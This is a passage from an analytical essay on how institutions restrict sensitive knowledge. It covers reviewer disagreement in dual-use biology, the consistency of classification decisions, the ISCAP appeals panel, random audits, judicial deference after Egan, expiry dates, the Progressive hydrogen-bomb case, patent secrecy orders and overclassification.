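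Nobody seems to have compared regimes that publish their criteria with similar ones that keep them secret, so the choice rests on argument. Publishing is the better default, because the rule-writer can still withhold details that would help an attacker. Marshall and colleagues do something similar by publishing their categories and publicly tracking how often AI models refuse, while offering the test questions to AI developers.

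### How far reviewers agree on the same case

If reviewers given the same file reach different decisions, the outcome depends on who reads it. Greene and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this question in dual-use research. In 2021 they recruited 18 experts and 49 students, who each reviewed up to four real iGEM projects. Besides the insect project, these involved a fungus made deadlier to cockroaches, bacteria that produce the drug psilocybin, and proteins with building blocks not found in nature. Reviewers read four to eight pages on each project and worked through questions adapted from US government guidance. They then rated the risk from 1 to 5 and said which of eight safety measures they would recommend.

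For two of the projects, the experts' ratings spanned four of the five points on the scale. Pairs of experts agreed on about 60% of the measures. They agreed 81% of the time on the two most drastic measures, changing the project or stopping it, but only 53% of the time on the other six, where coin tosses would produce 50% agreement. Even the 81% is weak evidence that the experts judged the projects alike, because two people who each rejected drastic measures at random nine times out of ten would agree 82% of the time.

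The experts were less worried on average than the students, but they agreed with each other no more than the students did. Their estimates of the share of current synthetic biology research that could be of dual-use concern ranged from 3% to 100%. The government's questions didn't help much either. The students rated each project before and after working through them, and their average ratings hardly changed.

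US rules at the time required institutions to review such research in groups of at least five. If a quarter of all experts would consider stopping the insect project, as in this sample, the chance that a random group of five includes none of them is 0.75^5, or about 24%. For the psilocybin project, which one expert in eight would consider stopping, the chance is 51%. To have a 95% chance of including at least one such expert, a panel would need 11 members for the insect project and 23 for the psilocybin project. Few institutions could assemble a panel of 23, but an institution could ask more people for short written opinions before a small panel meets.

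Greene and colleagues point out that their results probably overstate disagreement in practice, because they chose borderline projects and their reviewers worked alone and could not question the students who had done the work. Only eight to eleven experts rated each project. But easy cases hardly need a gatekeeper, and discussion can make a group more confident in an opinion its members already share.

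Some of the disagreement looks fixable. Reviewers may have differed over psilocybin because the instructions didn't say whether making illegal drugs counts as dual use. Greene and colleagues recommend asking reviewers to name the specific harm they fear and explain how it would happen. A panel could then see whether its members disagree about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

Experts may agree more often when the question is narrower. The three security experts who rated the 430 proofs of concept for Saebo and colleagues had detailed instructions and only had to judge how much work remained before an attack. Pairs gave exactly the same rating 52.5% of the time, and in 82.4% of comparisons both ratings fell on the same side of the line between safe and risky. In the remaining comparisons, more than one in six, one expert would have released something that the other would have withheld.

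For state secrets, the best evidence is indirect. Souza, Coelho and colleagues, including the historian Matthew Connelly, trained software on nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s (*Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, 2016). The software used each cable's text, subject, sender and recipient, and other information available before the cable was sent. When tested on cables left out of the training, it identified 90% of the classified ones, with fewer than 11% false positives.

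So officials were not marking cables at random. But software could learn their pattern just as easily if every embassy overclassified the same subjects. Using only the sender and recipient, the software found 95% of the cables with any restriction, though a third of those it flagged had none. This suggests that officials' markings partly followed who was writing to whom. That may have been reasonable for arms-control negotiators, who handled secrets every day.

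The software had the most trouble with cables marked "Limited Official Use", a label that, unlike "Secret" and "Confidential", was not defined by the damage disclosure could cause. This fits the view that written definitions make decisions more consistent, but these cables may also have been hard to tell from others because they were only mildly sensitive.

Souza and colleagues examined the software's apparent mistakes and found that many were human errors. Hundreds of cables listed as unclassified were confidential according to their own text. Officials had received others as secret but forwarded them as unclassified, including a report of what Lebanese Christian leaders had said about ceasefire talks. Experts with security clearances judged that still others would have been highly sensitive at the time.

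None of this shows how often two officials would mark the same document the same way. Souza and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they had not seen a controlled experiment on the question, and there still seems to be none. The closest evidence they found was the review of Hillary Clinton's private emails, in which officials later judged 6.9% of the messages to be classified. But that review did not count the messages that Clinton and her staff had correctly protected or had overclassified, and nobody had measured the error rate in the rest of the State Department. An agency could run a proper test fairly cheaply by removing the markings from a few hundred old documents, giving the same set to officials in different offices, and counting how often they agree.

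## Checking the gatekeepers' judgement

If two officials would mark the same document differently, at least one is wrong, and a regime needs a way to find out which. The table lists the main checks, ordered roughly from least to most independent of the gatekeeper.

| Check | Material available | Power over the decision | Usual way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader | The whole file | Can stop it before it takes effect | Pick a deferential colleague |
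| Internal appeal | The file and the applicant's reply | Can reverse it | Delay the appeal |
| Inspector general | Files and staff across the agency | Usually advice only | Accept the advice and do nothing |
| Outside appeal panel | Files in the cases people appeal | Can reverse those decisions | Send files late, or ignore the ruling in similar cases |
| Court | Evidence from both sides, sometimes in private | Can strike down unlawful decisions | Argue that judges have no power to review it |
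| Legislature | Whatever officials hand over | Can change the rules and the budget | Withhold the material |
| Published statistics | Totals | None | Change what counts |
| Automatic expiry | The date | Ends every restriction without an exemption | Get an exemption |

A second reader should write down a verdict before seeing the first reader's. If each reader misses one dangerous detail in five and they judge independently, only 4% of such details will get past both. That share rises to 12% if the second reader copies the first in half of all cases.

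An internal appeal lets the applicant respond to a refusal, but the agency controls the timetable. In 1983 the US Navy refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, and dismissed him before its own appeals board had ruled. The board later upheld the refusal, according to the US Supreme Court's opinion in his case. A company that hears appeals from its own customers also controls the timetable.

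Inspectors can look for mistakes that nobody has complained about. In fiscal year 2024 the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) visited an agency whose classification guide met the rules, but none of the employees it interviewed knew the guide existed. Unlike most inspectors, ISOO can require an agency to declassify information classified in breach of the rules, but it made only five on-site inspections that year. Published totals also need checking. During a visit, ISOO found that most of the hundreds of classified documents one agency had reported creating were email replies and forwards.

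### The classification appeals panel

The best-documented outside check on American secrecy is the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), which President Clinton set up in 1995. Its members represent the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor. The CIA can add a voting member when the panel considers CIA information. The panel decides by majority vote, so no agency can veto the release of its own secrets. Several members work for bodies that classify information themselves, so the panel is independent of the agency in each case but not of the government.

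Members of the public can ask an agency to review a particular classified document. If the agency refuses, they can appeal within the agency and then to ISCAP. Under rules that ISOO (2026) restated in an August notice, they can also go straight to ISCAP if the agency hasn't answered the request within a year or the internal appeal within 180 days.

The right to go straight to the panel can lapse quickly. ISCAP turned away one requester who had appealed to the FBI in August 2021 and received no answer in time. The requester could have gone to the panel only between 20 February and 21 April 2022. The FBI still had to process the appeal, but the panel would no longer take it over if the FBI failed to answer.

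People with clearances can challenge a classification. Only one such challenge, from the National Security Agency, reached the panel in fiscal year 2024. The panel upheld the classification but told the agency to mark more precisely which portions were secret.

When the panel decides a case, it usually releases at least some of the material. The table draws on ISCAP's *Federal Panel Releases Communiqué For 2002* (2003), the Federation of American Scientists' *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions*, a 2019 ISCAP staff presentation and ISOO's report for 2024.

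| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Agency upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 to about 2011 | 1,195 | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| 2002 alone | 101 | 11% | 55% | 34% |
| Fiscal 2018 | 145 | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| Fiscal 2019 | 88 | 25% | 28% | 47% |
| Fiscal 2024 | 33 | 61% | 18% | 21% |

The yearly percentages vary widely partly because there are few documents each year. In 2024 one appeal, about military intelligence on Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War, accounted for 18 of the 33 documents. The documents released in full were also short, making up only 140 of the 436 pages reviewed.

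Still, officials from agencies with secrets of their own have repeatedly overruled other agencies. Perhaps it is enough that they did not make the original decision and so don't have to defend it. Their rulings have had less effect on later decisions. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) praised the panel's fairness but found that its example had not appreciably changed how some agencies behaved.

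The panel's main problem is delay. It had 221 appeals waiting in fiscal year 2010, 1,250 in 2018 and about 1,200 in 2024. In 2024 it decided 14 appeals, closed another 44 that were invalid or withdrawn, and received 34 new ones. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take about 50 years. One of the cases it decided, about American involvement in Laos in 1961, had an appeal number from 2014.

In *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026), ISOO's director, Michael Thomas, announced reforms in August 2026. More than 1,200 appeals were still waiting, over half because an agency had missed a deadline. The panel can now vote to send such cases back to the agency. An agency that failed to answer a request within a year then gets another year, plus 30 days for the paperwork, while the case stays on the panel's list. This may produce some decisions, but it also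 gives a late agency more time. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) had recommended penalties for agencies that don't hand over records within a reasonable time, and the notice sets none. The article also accepted the agencies' point about workload and proposed giving them two years before a requester could go straight to the panel.

The notice's rules on precedent are more promising. Agencies must now update their classification guides to reflect the panel's rulings, and the panel's staff will ask them to confirm that they have. Since one guide governs thousands of later decisions, a single ruling could correct more mistakes this way than the panel could through appeals. ISOO's inspectors will have to check that the guides really change.

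### Reversal rates and random audits

In fiscal year 2024 the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) released all or part of 79% of the documents it decided. This figure doesn't show how often agencies withhold documents by mistake, because people choose which decisions to appeal. Suppose an agency withholds 10,000 documents, 500 of them by mistake. Researchers who know the subject appeal against 100, 75 of which were withheld by mistake, and the panel reverses those 75. Its reversal rate is 75%, while the agency's error rate is 5%. If the agency had made 5,000 mistakes and the researchers had still identified 75 of them in 100 appeals, the reversal rate would be the same, but the error rate would be 50%.

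Real appeals are not a random sample. According to LLRX, a small group of researchers files most of them, and the panel doesn't take them in order of arrival. Nobody can ask for a document without some idea that it exists. A reversal may also reflect the passage of time, because a document about Laos that needed protection in 1961 may be harmless now.

To estimate the error rate, an auditor has to draw decisions at random, hide the original verdicts and ask qualified people to judge the cases again. If they find 20 errors in 100 cases, the best estimate is 20%, but the sample might have been lucky or unlucky. A standard formula for the range of plausible true rates is

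(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of errors in the sample, *n* is the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 100, the range is roughly 13% to 29%. A sample of 100 would contain 20 or more errors only about 3% of the time if the true rate were 13%, and 20 or fewer about as often if it were 29%.

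With 80 errors in 400 cases, the range narrows to between 16% and 24%. The total number of decisions hardly matters, so a sample of 100 is about as informative for an agency that makes 49 million decisions as for one that makes 50,000. An audit therefore takes much less work than reviewing every decision.

ISOO's document checks are the closest thing to such an audit. ISOO found faults in 34% of the 161 documents it checked, but these came from five agencies it had picked for inspection, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of the government. The same result from a random sample of all classified documents would imply a true rate between about 27% and 42%.

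Auditors make mistakes too. Suppose they spot every bad decision but also wrongly fault 10% of the good ones. If they reported errors in 20 of 100 decisions, the true error rate would be about 11%, and nearly half of the reported errors would be false. Two auditors should therefore judge each case separately, and the published audit should include how often they disagree.

### Why an audit has to include approvals

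Scientists who have to cut a paper and people who are refused a clearance know about the decision and can complain. Someone the gatekeeper wrongly approves has no reason to complain, and others may not discover the mistake until harm occurs. In 2024, for example, all four appeals in the US pathogen programme came from people it had refused.

A gatekeeper who hears only about mistaken refusals may start approving too much. An auditor who looks only for mistaken approvals will push gatekeepers to refuse too much, which is a risk with the 2026 biology policy's audits of researchers' "no danger" statements. Auditors need to sample refusals and approvals separately, because a combined sample would consist mostly of whichever was more common.

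Mistaken approvals can be so rare that a small sample misses them. If one approval in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 100 will contain no mistakes about 90% of the time. If auditors check 300 and find none, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1%. Among the 4,210 approvals that the pathogen programme granted in 2024, that could still mean about 40 people were approved by mistake. It makes sense to sample more heavily from the approvals that could do the most harm, then adjust for this when estimating the overall rate.

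The auditors also have to repeat the work, since a file can look complete when it isn't. Interviewing the same neighbours and employers again in a small random sample of cases from USIS, the firm that investigated Edward Snowden, would probably have exposed any unfinished investigations much sooner. Auditors can also submit invented applications that should fail and count how many are approved.

### Egan and judicial deference

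Judges are harder for an agency to influence than its own reviewers, but US courts seldom examine whether a clearance decision was right. The main reason is Thomas Egan's case. Egan had convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, and he hadn't listed two earlier gun convictions on his job application. He had also admitted past drinking problems. He told the Navy that he had paid his debt to society and that alcohol had not been a problem for three years.

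After the Navy dismissed him, Egan went to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board could check whether the Navy had followed the required procedure, but not whether it was right to refuse him a security clearance. This is an example of judicial deference, in which judges accept an official's judgement without making their own.

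Justice Harry Blackmun's majority opinion gives the main arguments for it. A clearance decision is a prediction of what someone might do, perhaps under pressure, and security officials have more experience making such predictions than outsiders do. The rules also allow a clearance only when it is clearly consistent with national security, so decisions should "err, if they must, on the side of denials". The board normally asks whether the employer's case is more likely true than not. If it had applied that test directly to the risk, someone with a 40% chance of betraying secrets could have kept a clearance.

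Justice Byron White, writing for the three dissenters, thought Congress had meant every dismissed employee to get a hearing on the reasons. A separate law on security dismissals provided for such a hearing inside the agency, but the Navy had dismissed Egan under the ordinary procedure, and the majority's reading denied him a hearing on the reasons under that procedure too. White also doubted that a hearing would endanger secrets, because Egan's case seemed to involve no sensitive information, the board could have read any such material in private, and courts had decided earlier clearance cases without documented harm.

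The ruling in *Egan* interpreted a statute, and the Court left Congress free to change the rule. Fisher argues in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (2009), a memorandum for the Law Library of Congress, that lower courts often overlooked this because Blackmun also wrote at length about the president's constitutional powers. *Security-Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights* (Goldberg, 2022) describes how most courts came to treat the case as a nearly complete bar on reviewing individual decisions.

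Four months after *Egan*, the Supreme Court allowed a CIA employee to bring constitutional claims over his dismissal, having found no clear sign that Congress had meant to keep such claims out of court. The agency had dismissed him after he volunteered that he was gay. He eventually lost, partly because an appeals court accepted that the CIA had judged him individually rather than under a blanket policy. A written rule against gay employees would thus have been easier to challenge than case-by-case decisions with the same result.

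Goldberg proposes that courts review a clearance decision when the person affected has independent evidence that it violated constitutional rights. Someone with only a suspicion could not use a lawsuit to search secret files. An official who put a discriminatory motive in an email could no longer rely on *Egan*, but the proposal is weak against careful officials, who don't leave such emails.

President Trump revoked the security clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, without the usual individual assessment. In December 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) temporarily blocked the revocation. Four earlier rulings had protected law firms from similar treatment. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, Judge Amir Ali drew a similar distinction, accepting that courts may not second-guess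 a prediction about security but holding that they can review how the government revoked a clearance. He found that this revocation was probably retaliation.

The government appealed and called the ruling an "extraordinary order" that overrode the president's judgement on national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored*. The ACLU of D.C. (2026) replied in a brief supporting Zaid that Congress's legislation on clearances shows the president's power over them is not absolute. At the hearing in May 2026, a government lawyer argued that courts could not intervene even if a president revoked a clearance because its holder refused to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*.

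The case for deference is weakest in the bribe example. Blackmun was right that judges have no special skill at predicting betrayal, but an official who revokes a clearance over an unpaid bribe isn't predicting betrayal, and judges have plenty of experience with bribery. The sensible rule is for courts to check whether the official made an honest prediction and, if so, defer to it.

Courts also defer to the government on security matters other than clearances. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that in September 2026 a divided appeals panel accepted the Pentagon's security grounds for excluding Anthropic's AI models from its supply chain. Courts have looked more closely at the merits when the government has tried to stop people from publishing, as in the *Progressive* case over a hydrogen-bomb article and Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit over encryption.

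Congress could settle much of this with a law that lets judges or a board review clearance decisions, though a president might challenge it. Congress can also demand information, but Fisher lists several times when executive officials cited *Egan* to argue that the president controls Congress's access to secrets. Members can ask the Public Interest Declassification Board to review particular records, and both chambers have recently done so, but the board can only recommend release.

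### Expiry dates

All of these checks require someone to act, but an expiry date ends a restriction even if everyone has forgotten it. A gatekeeper who wants to extend the restriction must find a reason. Under Executive Order 13526, an official who classifies information must set a date or event for its release, normally within ten years and at most 25. Historically valuable records lose their classification automatically when they are 25 years old unless an exemption applies, and some exemptions last until the records are 50 or 75 years old. In August, ISOO (2026) published a new list of the exemptions ISCAP has approved.

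Agencies can weaken an expiry rule by asking for broad exemptions or by leaving out the date. One of the nine classification guides that ISOO examined in fiscal year 2024 failed to specify dates or events properly. Having ISCAP approve the exemptions helps, because the agency that wants to keep a secret has to persuade people from other agencies. Secret nuclear weapons data fall under a separate law and never expire automatically.

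Keeping a diplomatic cable secret for 25 years may be reasonable, but that is far too long for a gene sequence that other laboratories need for a treatment. Rules for scientific results could require a new decision after a year, or as soon as a treatment exists. But automatic release would be reckless for some results, because instructions for making a dangerous virus may be no safer to publish after 25 years. In those cases, the expiry date should trigger a new review by someone who did not make the first decision.

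### A minimum set of checks

A new regime could start with these six:

1. The gatekeeper records the reasons for each decision, since nobody can check a judgement without knowing what it rested on.
2. A second reader judges the case separately before anyone releases something dangerous or withholds a result completely. A mistaken release is permanent, and a complete ban leaves outsiders nothing to examine.
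3. An appeal panel that the gatekeeper doesn't control can get the file and reverse the decision. It needs enough staff to decide within months, and the power to go ahead when the gatekeeper misses a deadline. Releasing the material automatically would make the public bear the risk of an official's delay.
4. Independent auditors review random samples of refusals and approvals every year and publish an error rate for each, because appeals miss most mistakes.
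5. Courts can overturn decisions that broke the rules or had nothing to do with security. The government can replace its own reviewers much more easily than it can replace judges.
6. Every restriction has an expiry date, and someone other than the original gatekeeper must approve any renewal. This protects people who would benefit from the knowledge but don't know that anyone is withholding it.

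## How restriction has fared in classified research

The expiry dates in Executive Order 13526 do not apply to nuclear weapons data, which are secret from the start and stay secret until an official releases them. This doctrine, known as "born secret", applies no matter who worked the information out or how. Most other information is open until an official classifies it, and officials can classify only what the government produced, owns or controls.

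### The Atomic Energy Acts

According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, treated everything about atomic energy as secret from the start. After the war, many of its scientists wanted to end the controls, and the bill that became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was fairly liberal at first. After news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, Congress toughened the bill and renamed its "Dissemination of Information" section "Control of Information".

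The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. According to a Physics World review of his book *Restricted Data* (2021), the historian Alex Wellerstein points out that officials could read this definition as covering new information no matter who produced it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies into nuclear power but kept the definition and added weapon design to it. It forbids anyone to disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe that this will injure the United States or help a foreign country, and the government can ask a court to block a disclosure before it happens. The law also requires the government to keep reviewing the data and release whatever it can publish without undue risk (42 U.S.C. § 2162).

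Someone who has never seen a government document can therefore break the law by publishing their own work. In *‘Born Classified’*, the media lawyer James Goodale (1979) noted that the government had to show only that the information fit the legal definition and that the publisher had the knowledge the law required, not that anyone had classified or leaked the information. Outsiders may have trouble finding out what is restricted, because the detailed classification guides are often secret too.

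From the 1960s, companies working on uranium centrifuges and laser fusion ran into these rules, according to Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*. One of them, KMS Industries of Michigan, based its fusion research on physicist Keith Brueckner's ideas. Wellerstein writes that the government threatened the company with legal action and blocked its patents while its debts grew. The government most recently classified privately produced nuclear information in 2001, according to Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021). That case concerned a method of enriching uranium with lasers.

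### United States v. The Progressive

The doctrine's main test in court came from Howard Morland, a freelance journalist who wanted the United States to give up nuclear weapons. He had an economics degree, a few undergraduate science courses and no security clearance. In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, commissioned him to write about the secrecy around nuclear weapons production.

Morland (2005) later described his sources to a law school symposium. He read two encyclopaedia articles on the hydrogen bomb, one by Edward Teller, who had helped invent it. He took unclassified tours of six of the seven factories that made the bomb's parts, and he interviewed physicists. Some of what he learned may still have been secret. A Manhattan Project veteran looked at the drawing printed with Teller's article and told him what was missing, and Morland could then work out the rest. When a congressman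 sent the Energy Department a list of Morland's questions about plutonium, the department classified the questions.

In February 1979 the magazine sent the department his article and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

The Secretaries of State and Defense swore that publication would help more countries get hydrogen bombs. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the bomb, swore that the public literature did not contain the concepts in the article. But Theodore Postol of Argonne National Laboratory swore that any competent physicist could derive them from Teller's encyclopaedia article. Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at the Livermore laboratory, also disputed the government's technical claims.

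Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin banned publication of the disputed passages in late March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), he accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article without a large industry and many scientists, but he thought it might save a medium-sized country time by helping it avoid approaches that would fail. He cited the "disparity of risk" between a mistaken ban, which would violate a freedom of the press that a later court could restore, and a mistaken release, which "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

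Warren was right that only one of these mistakes is reversible. But in terms of the break-even rule, he found the harm *H* enormous without estimating Δ*p*, how much a ban would lower the chance of it. If a judge skips that estimate, a large enough harm can justify suppressing almost anything on the subject. Warren also declined to appoint experts to advise him, because he thought they would only add opinions. He offered the parties mediation by two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer, all with clearances, but they did not agree to it.

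Morland and the editors could not see the secret evidence against them because they had refused security clearances, which would have required them to sign secrecy agreements. Their lawyers accepted clearances and then could not tell their clients what they had read.

The secrecy broke down over the next six months. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report on hydrogen bomb tests on an open shelf in the Los Alamos library. The government said it had declassified the report by mistake, and Warren ruled that such a mistake did not put the contents in the public domain. Scientists at Argonne complained to a senator that the government's affidavits had confirmed that Morland was largely right. The Energy Department classified their letter, but a student newspaper at Berkeley printed it in June.

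Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, then explained his own deductions in a letter to another senator. The *Madison Press Connection* published it on 16 September. The Justice Department dropped its cases against *The Progressive* and the Berkeley newspaper the next day, as The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit (1979) dismissed the appeal on 1 October, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

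A month later Morland published a full page of corrections, some of them drawn from documents that became public because of the case. He later said that the ideas the government had tried to suppress "were wrong anyway". The lawsuit had thus helped him make his account more accurate.

Because the government withdrew, no appeals court decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's own ideas secret, or whether a judge can ban their publication in peacetime. The government has since been more cautious with at least one author. In 2015 the Energy Department asked the physicist Kenneth Ford to make extensive cuts to his history of the hydrogen bomb. He published it anyway, and the department did not try to stop him, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015). News of the dispute sent the book to the top of Amazon's nuclear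 physics list.

### Secret patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government suppress private ideas in any field. Patent Office staff screen new applications and send those on sensitive subjects to the defence agencies. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order if an agency head believes that disclosure would harm national security. The office then withholds the patent and does not publish the application. An inventor who knowingly discloses the invention can go to prison for two years. Each order lasts up to a year, but the Patent Office must renew it whenever the agency asks.

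A patent application can reveal more than the product it describes. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) gives the example of a Navy paint that kept ships' hulls clean for 18 months. A Navy lawyer testified in 1950 that he could give anyone a barrel of the paint without fear that they would soon copy it, but that the patent application would explain everything.

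In fiscal year 2025, 6,543 secrecy orders were in force, according to *Your patent sucks*, a transcribed video about patents. That is more than the 6,149 in force at the end of 1958. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces Patent Office figures, gives 6,471 for the end of fiscal 2024. Agencies obtained 356 new orders that year, nearly three times as many as the year before, and lifted 40. But 145 of the new orders were of the mildest type, which covers technology already under export control and allows the inventor to file for patents in some foreign countries.

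Most secrecy orders cover inventions that the government paid for or helped develop. Officials call the others "John Doe" orders, because they apply to private inventors with no government backing. These made up 76 of the 674 new orders from fiscal 2020 to 2024, or about 11%. There were 25 in 2023, none in 2024 and 18 in 2025.

Private inventors have little recourse. The House committee found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) thought John Doe orders might be vulnerable under the First Amendment, but it knew of no such challenge. Inventors can ask for compensation, but they filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department between 1945 and 1980, fewer than one per thousand orders. To prove a loss, an inventor needs evidence of what customers or investors would have paid, but the order forbids showing them the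 invention. One inventor went to trial and lost because the court found his evidence of damages speculative, according to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*.

Publicity has worked better, at least for academics. In July 1986 Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir of the Weizmann Institute in Israel applied for an American patent on a zero-knowledge proof of identity, which lets people prove that they know a secret, such as a password, without revealing any of it. The person being checked answers a series of random questions that only someone with the secret can answer reliably. In the simplest version, an impostor has an even chance of answering each question correctly, so the chance of answering 20 in a row is about one in a million. Someone who records the exchange learns nothing that would help them pass later.

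On 6 January 1987, three days before the government's deadline to act, the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on an invention at the Army's request. According to Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, the order required the inventors to warn every American who knew of the work that disclosing it could lead to prison, and to report every foreigner who knew of it. But they had already lectured on it the previous summer in Israel, Europe and the United States, including at a world congress of mathematicians.

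Shamir asked the organisers of an upcoming conference what to do about the paper he had sent them. The organisers told colleagues, and some of them called the National Security Agency (NSA). A *New York Times* reporter called it too. Within two days the government withdrew the order, officially because the inventors were not Americans. Nobody formally told Shamir for another six weeks. The NSA would not comment, but Shamir believed it had intervened on his behalf.

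The Army's reviewers apparently did not know that the work was foreign or already public. The NSA's cryptologists knew both facts, but nobody had consulted them. They followed the field closely, partly because American researchers had been sending them papers before publication under a voluntary scheme begun in 1981. The NSA could ask for changes but could not require them. By January 1988 it had received more than 500 papers, and it said it had asked for changes to only a few. Inventors without such contacts are in a weaker position, because a secrecy order also stops them from telling the public what the government has suppressed.

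### How much time secrecy bought

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. Klaus Fuchs, who had passed British vetting, was one of several spies who helped. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate that he saved the Soviet programme between six months and two years. A 1994 report by the Federation of American Scientists estimates that all the spies together saved it about two years. Soviet scientists later said that the stolen material had helped them avoid dead ends but left them many problems to solve.

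If those estimates are right, catching the spies in time would have extended the American monopoly to between February 1950 and August 1951. The estimates don't show how much secrecy as a whole prolonged the monopoly, because the spies did not obtain everything. The United States also revealed a great deal itself. The bombing of Hiroshima proved that an atomic bomb would work, and within a week the government was selling an official account of the project.

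The hydrogen bomb is better evidence that secrecy can delay a competitor. In April 1946 Fuchs attended a secret conference on the weapon at Los Alamos, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). But American scientists did not find a workable design until 1951, a year after his arrest, so he could not have given it to the Soviet Union. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one of similar design in 1955. Britain followed in 1957, China in 1967 and France in 1968.

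China took 32 months to get from its first atomic test to a hydrogen bomb, while France took eight and a half years. France had the stronger industry, but according to participants, its physicists spent years without the right idea, and a hint from a British scientist reportedly helped them. This supports Warren's view that a missing concept can delay a capable country. Even so, four other countries had worked out or acquired the secret within 16 years of the first American test. There is no public evidence that Morland's article helped anyone else do so.

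### What secrecy cost the research

Governments divide secret work into compartments so that each person knows only what the job requires. This limits what one spy can steal, but it also keeps useful information from people on the same side. In the late 1940s, the Atomic Energy Commission considered its hydrogen bomb research too secret to share with its military liaison committee, so the armed forces could not say whether they wanted the weapon.

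Richard Feynman, who ran a computing group at Los Alamos during the war, recalled that his young technicians solved three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers were for. After he got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months. The ninefold improvement is not a clean measure of how much secrecy had slowed the work, because the group also found better ways to organise it and Feynman was telling the story decades later. Still, it is hard to see how the technicians could have suggested better methods without knowing what they were calculating.

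Secrecy can also outlast its purpose. In 1963 the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application for radar-absorbing tiles, which were also classified. By 1970 the manufacturer had 27,000 pounds of secret scrap, according to the House committee. The Air Force expected to spend about $650,000 destroying it in a blast furnace, but molten residue would have stuck to the walls and made the furnace classified. The Air Force declassified the tiles instead. The secrecy order on the patent application stayed in force for more than four years afterward, even though the manufacturer had told the Air Force that the tiles had commercial uses.

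### How much is classified unnecessarily

Officials' estimates of overclassification run from about half of all secrets to nearly all of them. Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told a House subcommittee in 2004 that about half of classified material was overclassified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, said the same year that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been secret. Rodney McDaniel, a senior National Security Council official under President Reagan, thought only 10% of classification protected real secrets. In 1971 William Florence, a retired Air Force classification official, told Congress that at least 99.5% of classified defence documents could be released without harm.

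Reviewers who checked actual documents found lower rates of questionable classification. In 2006 GAO questioned the classification of 29 of 111 Defense Department documents, or 26%. The same year, the Information Security Oversight Office sampled records that agencies had removed from the open shelves of the National Archives. It found that 24% clearly did not qualify for classification and another 12% were doubtful. Neither sample represents the whole government, and the office's more recent figure of 34% mostly reflects faulty paperwork.

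The estimates differ partly because some people count documents and others count pieces of information. Suppose an agency has 100 secret documents of ten paragraphs each, and half of the documents contain two paragraphs that need protection. Then 50% of the documents are classified unnecessarily, but so are 90% of the paragraphs. An official who counts documents will agree with Haave, and one who counts paragraphs will agree with McDaniel. If nine-tenths of the sensitive paragraphs become harmless after some years, 99% of all the paragraphs no longer need protection, which is close to Florence's figure.

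The officials had also read different material and differed on how much risk was acceptable. Kean's commission was investigating attacks that had already happened, so much of what it read had probably lost its sensitivity. Someone planning a current operation would see more secrets that still matter. The officials who gave the highest figures had left the jobs in which they might have taken the blame for a leak.

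The classification system cost American taxpayers almost $17 billion in 2016. Much of that paid for vetting, guards and secure computers, which an agency would still need if it had half as many secrets.

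## How export controls on knowledge have fared

Export controls can apply to unclassified knowledge. An American may need a government licence to explain a sensitive technology to an Iranian colleague in the same laboratory. To judge how well this has worked, it helps to ask whether the knowledge spread anyway, whom the restriction burdened, and whether the officials who grant licences understood the field.

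### How a rule for goods came to cover information

A country that can't buy a missile part may be able to make one from the drawings. American export rules therefore cover both goods and technical data, which is the information needed to design, make or use a listed item.

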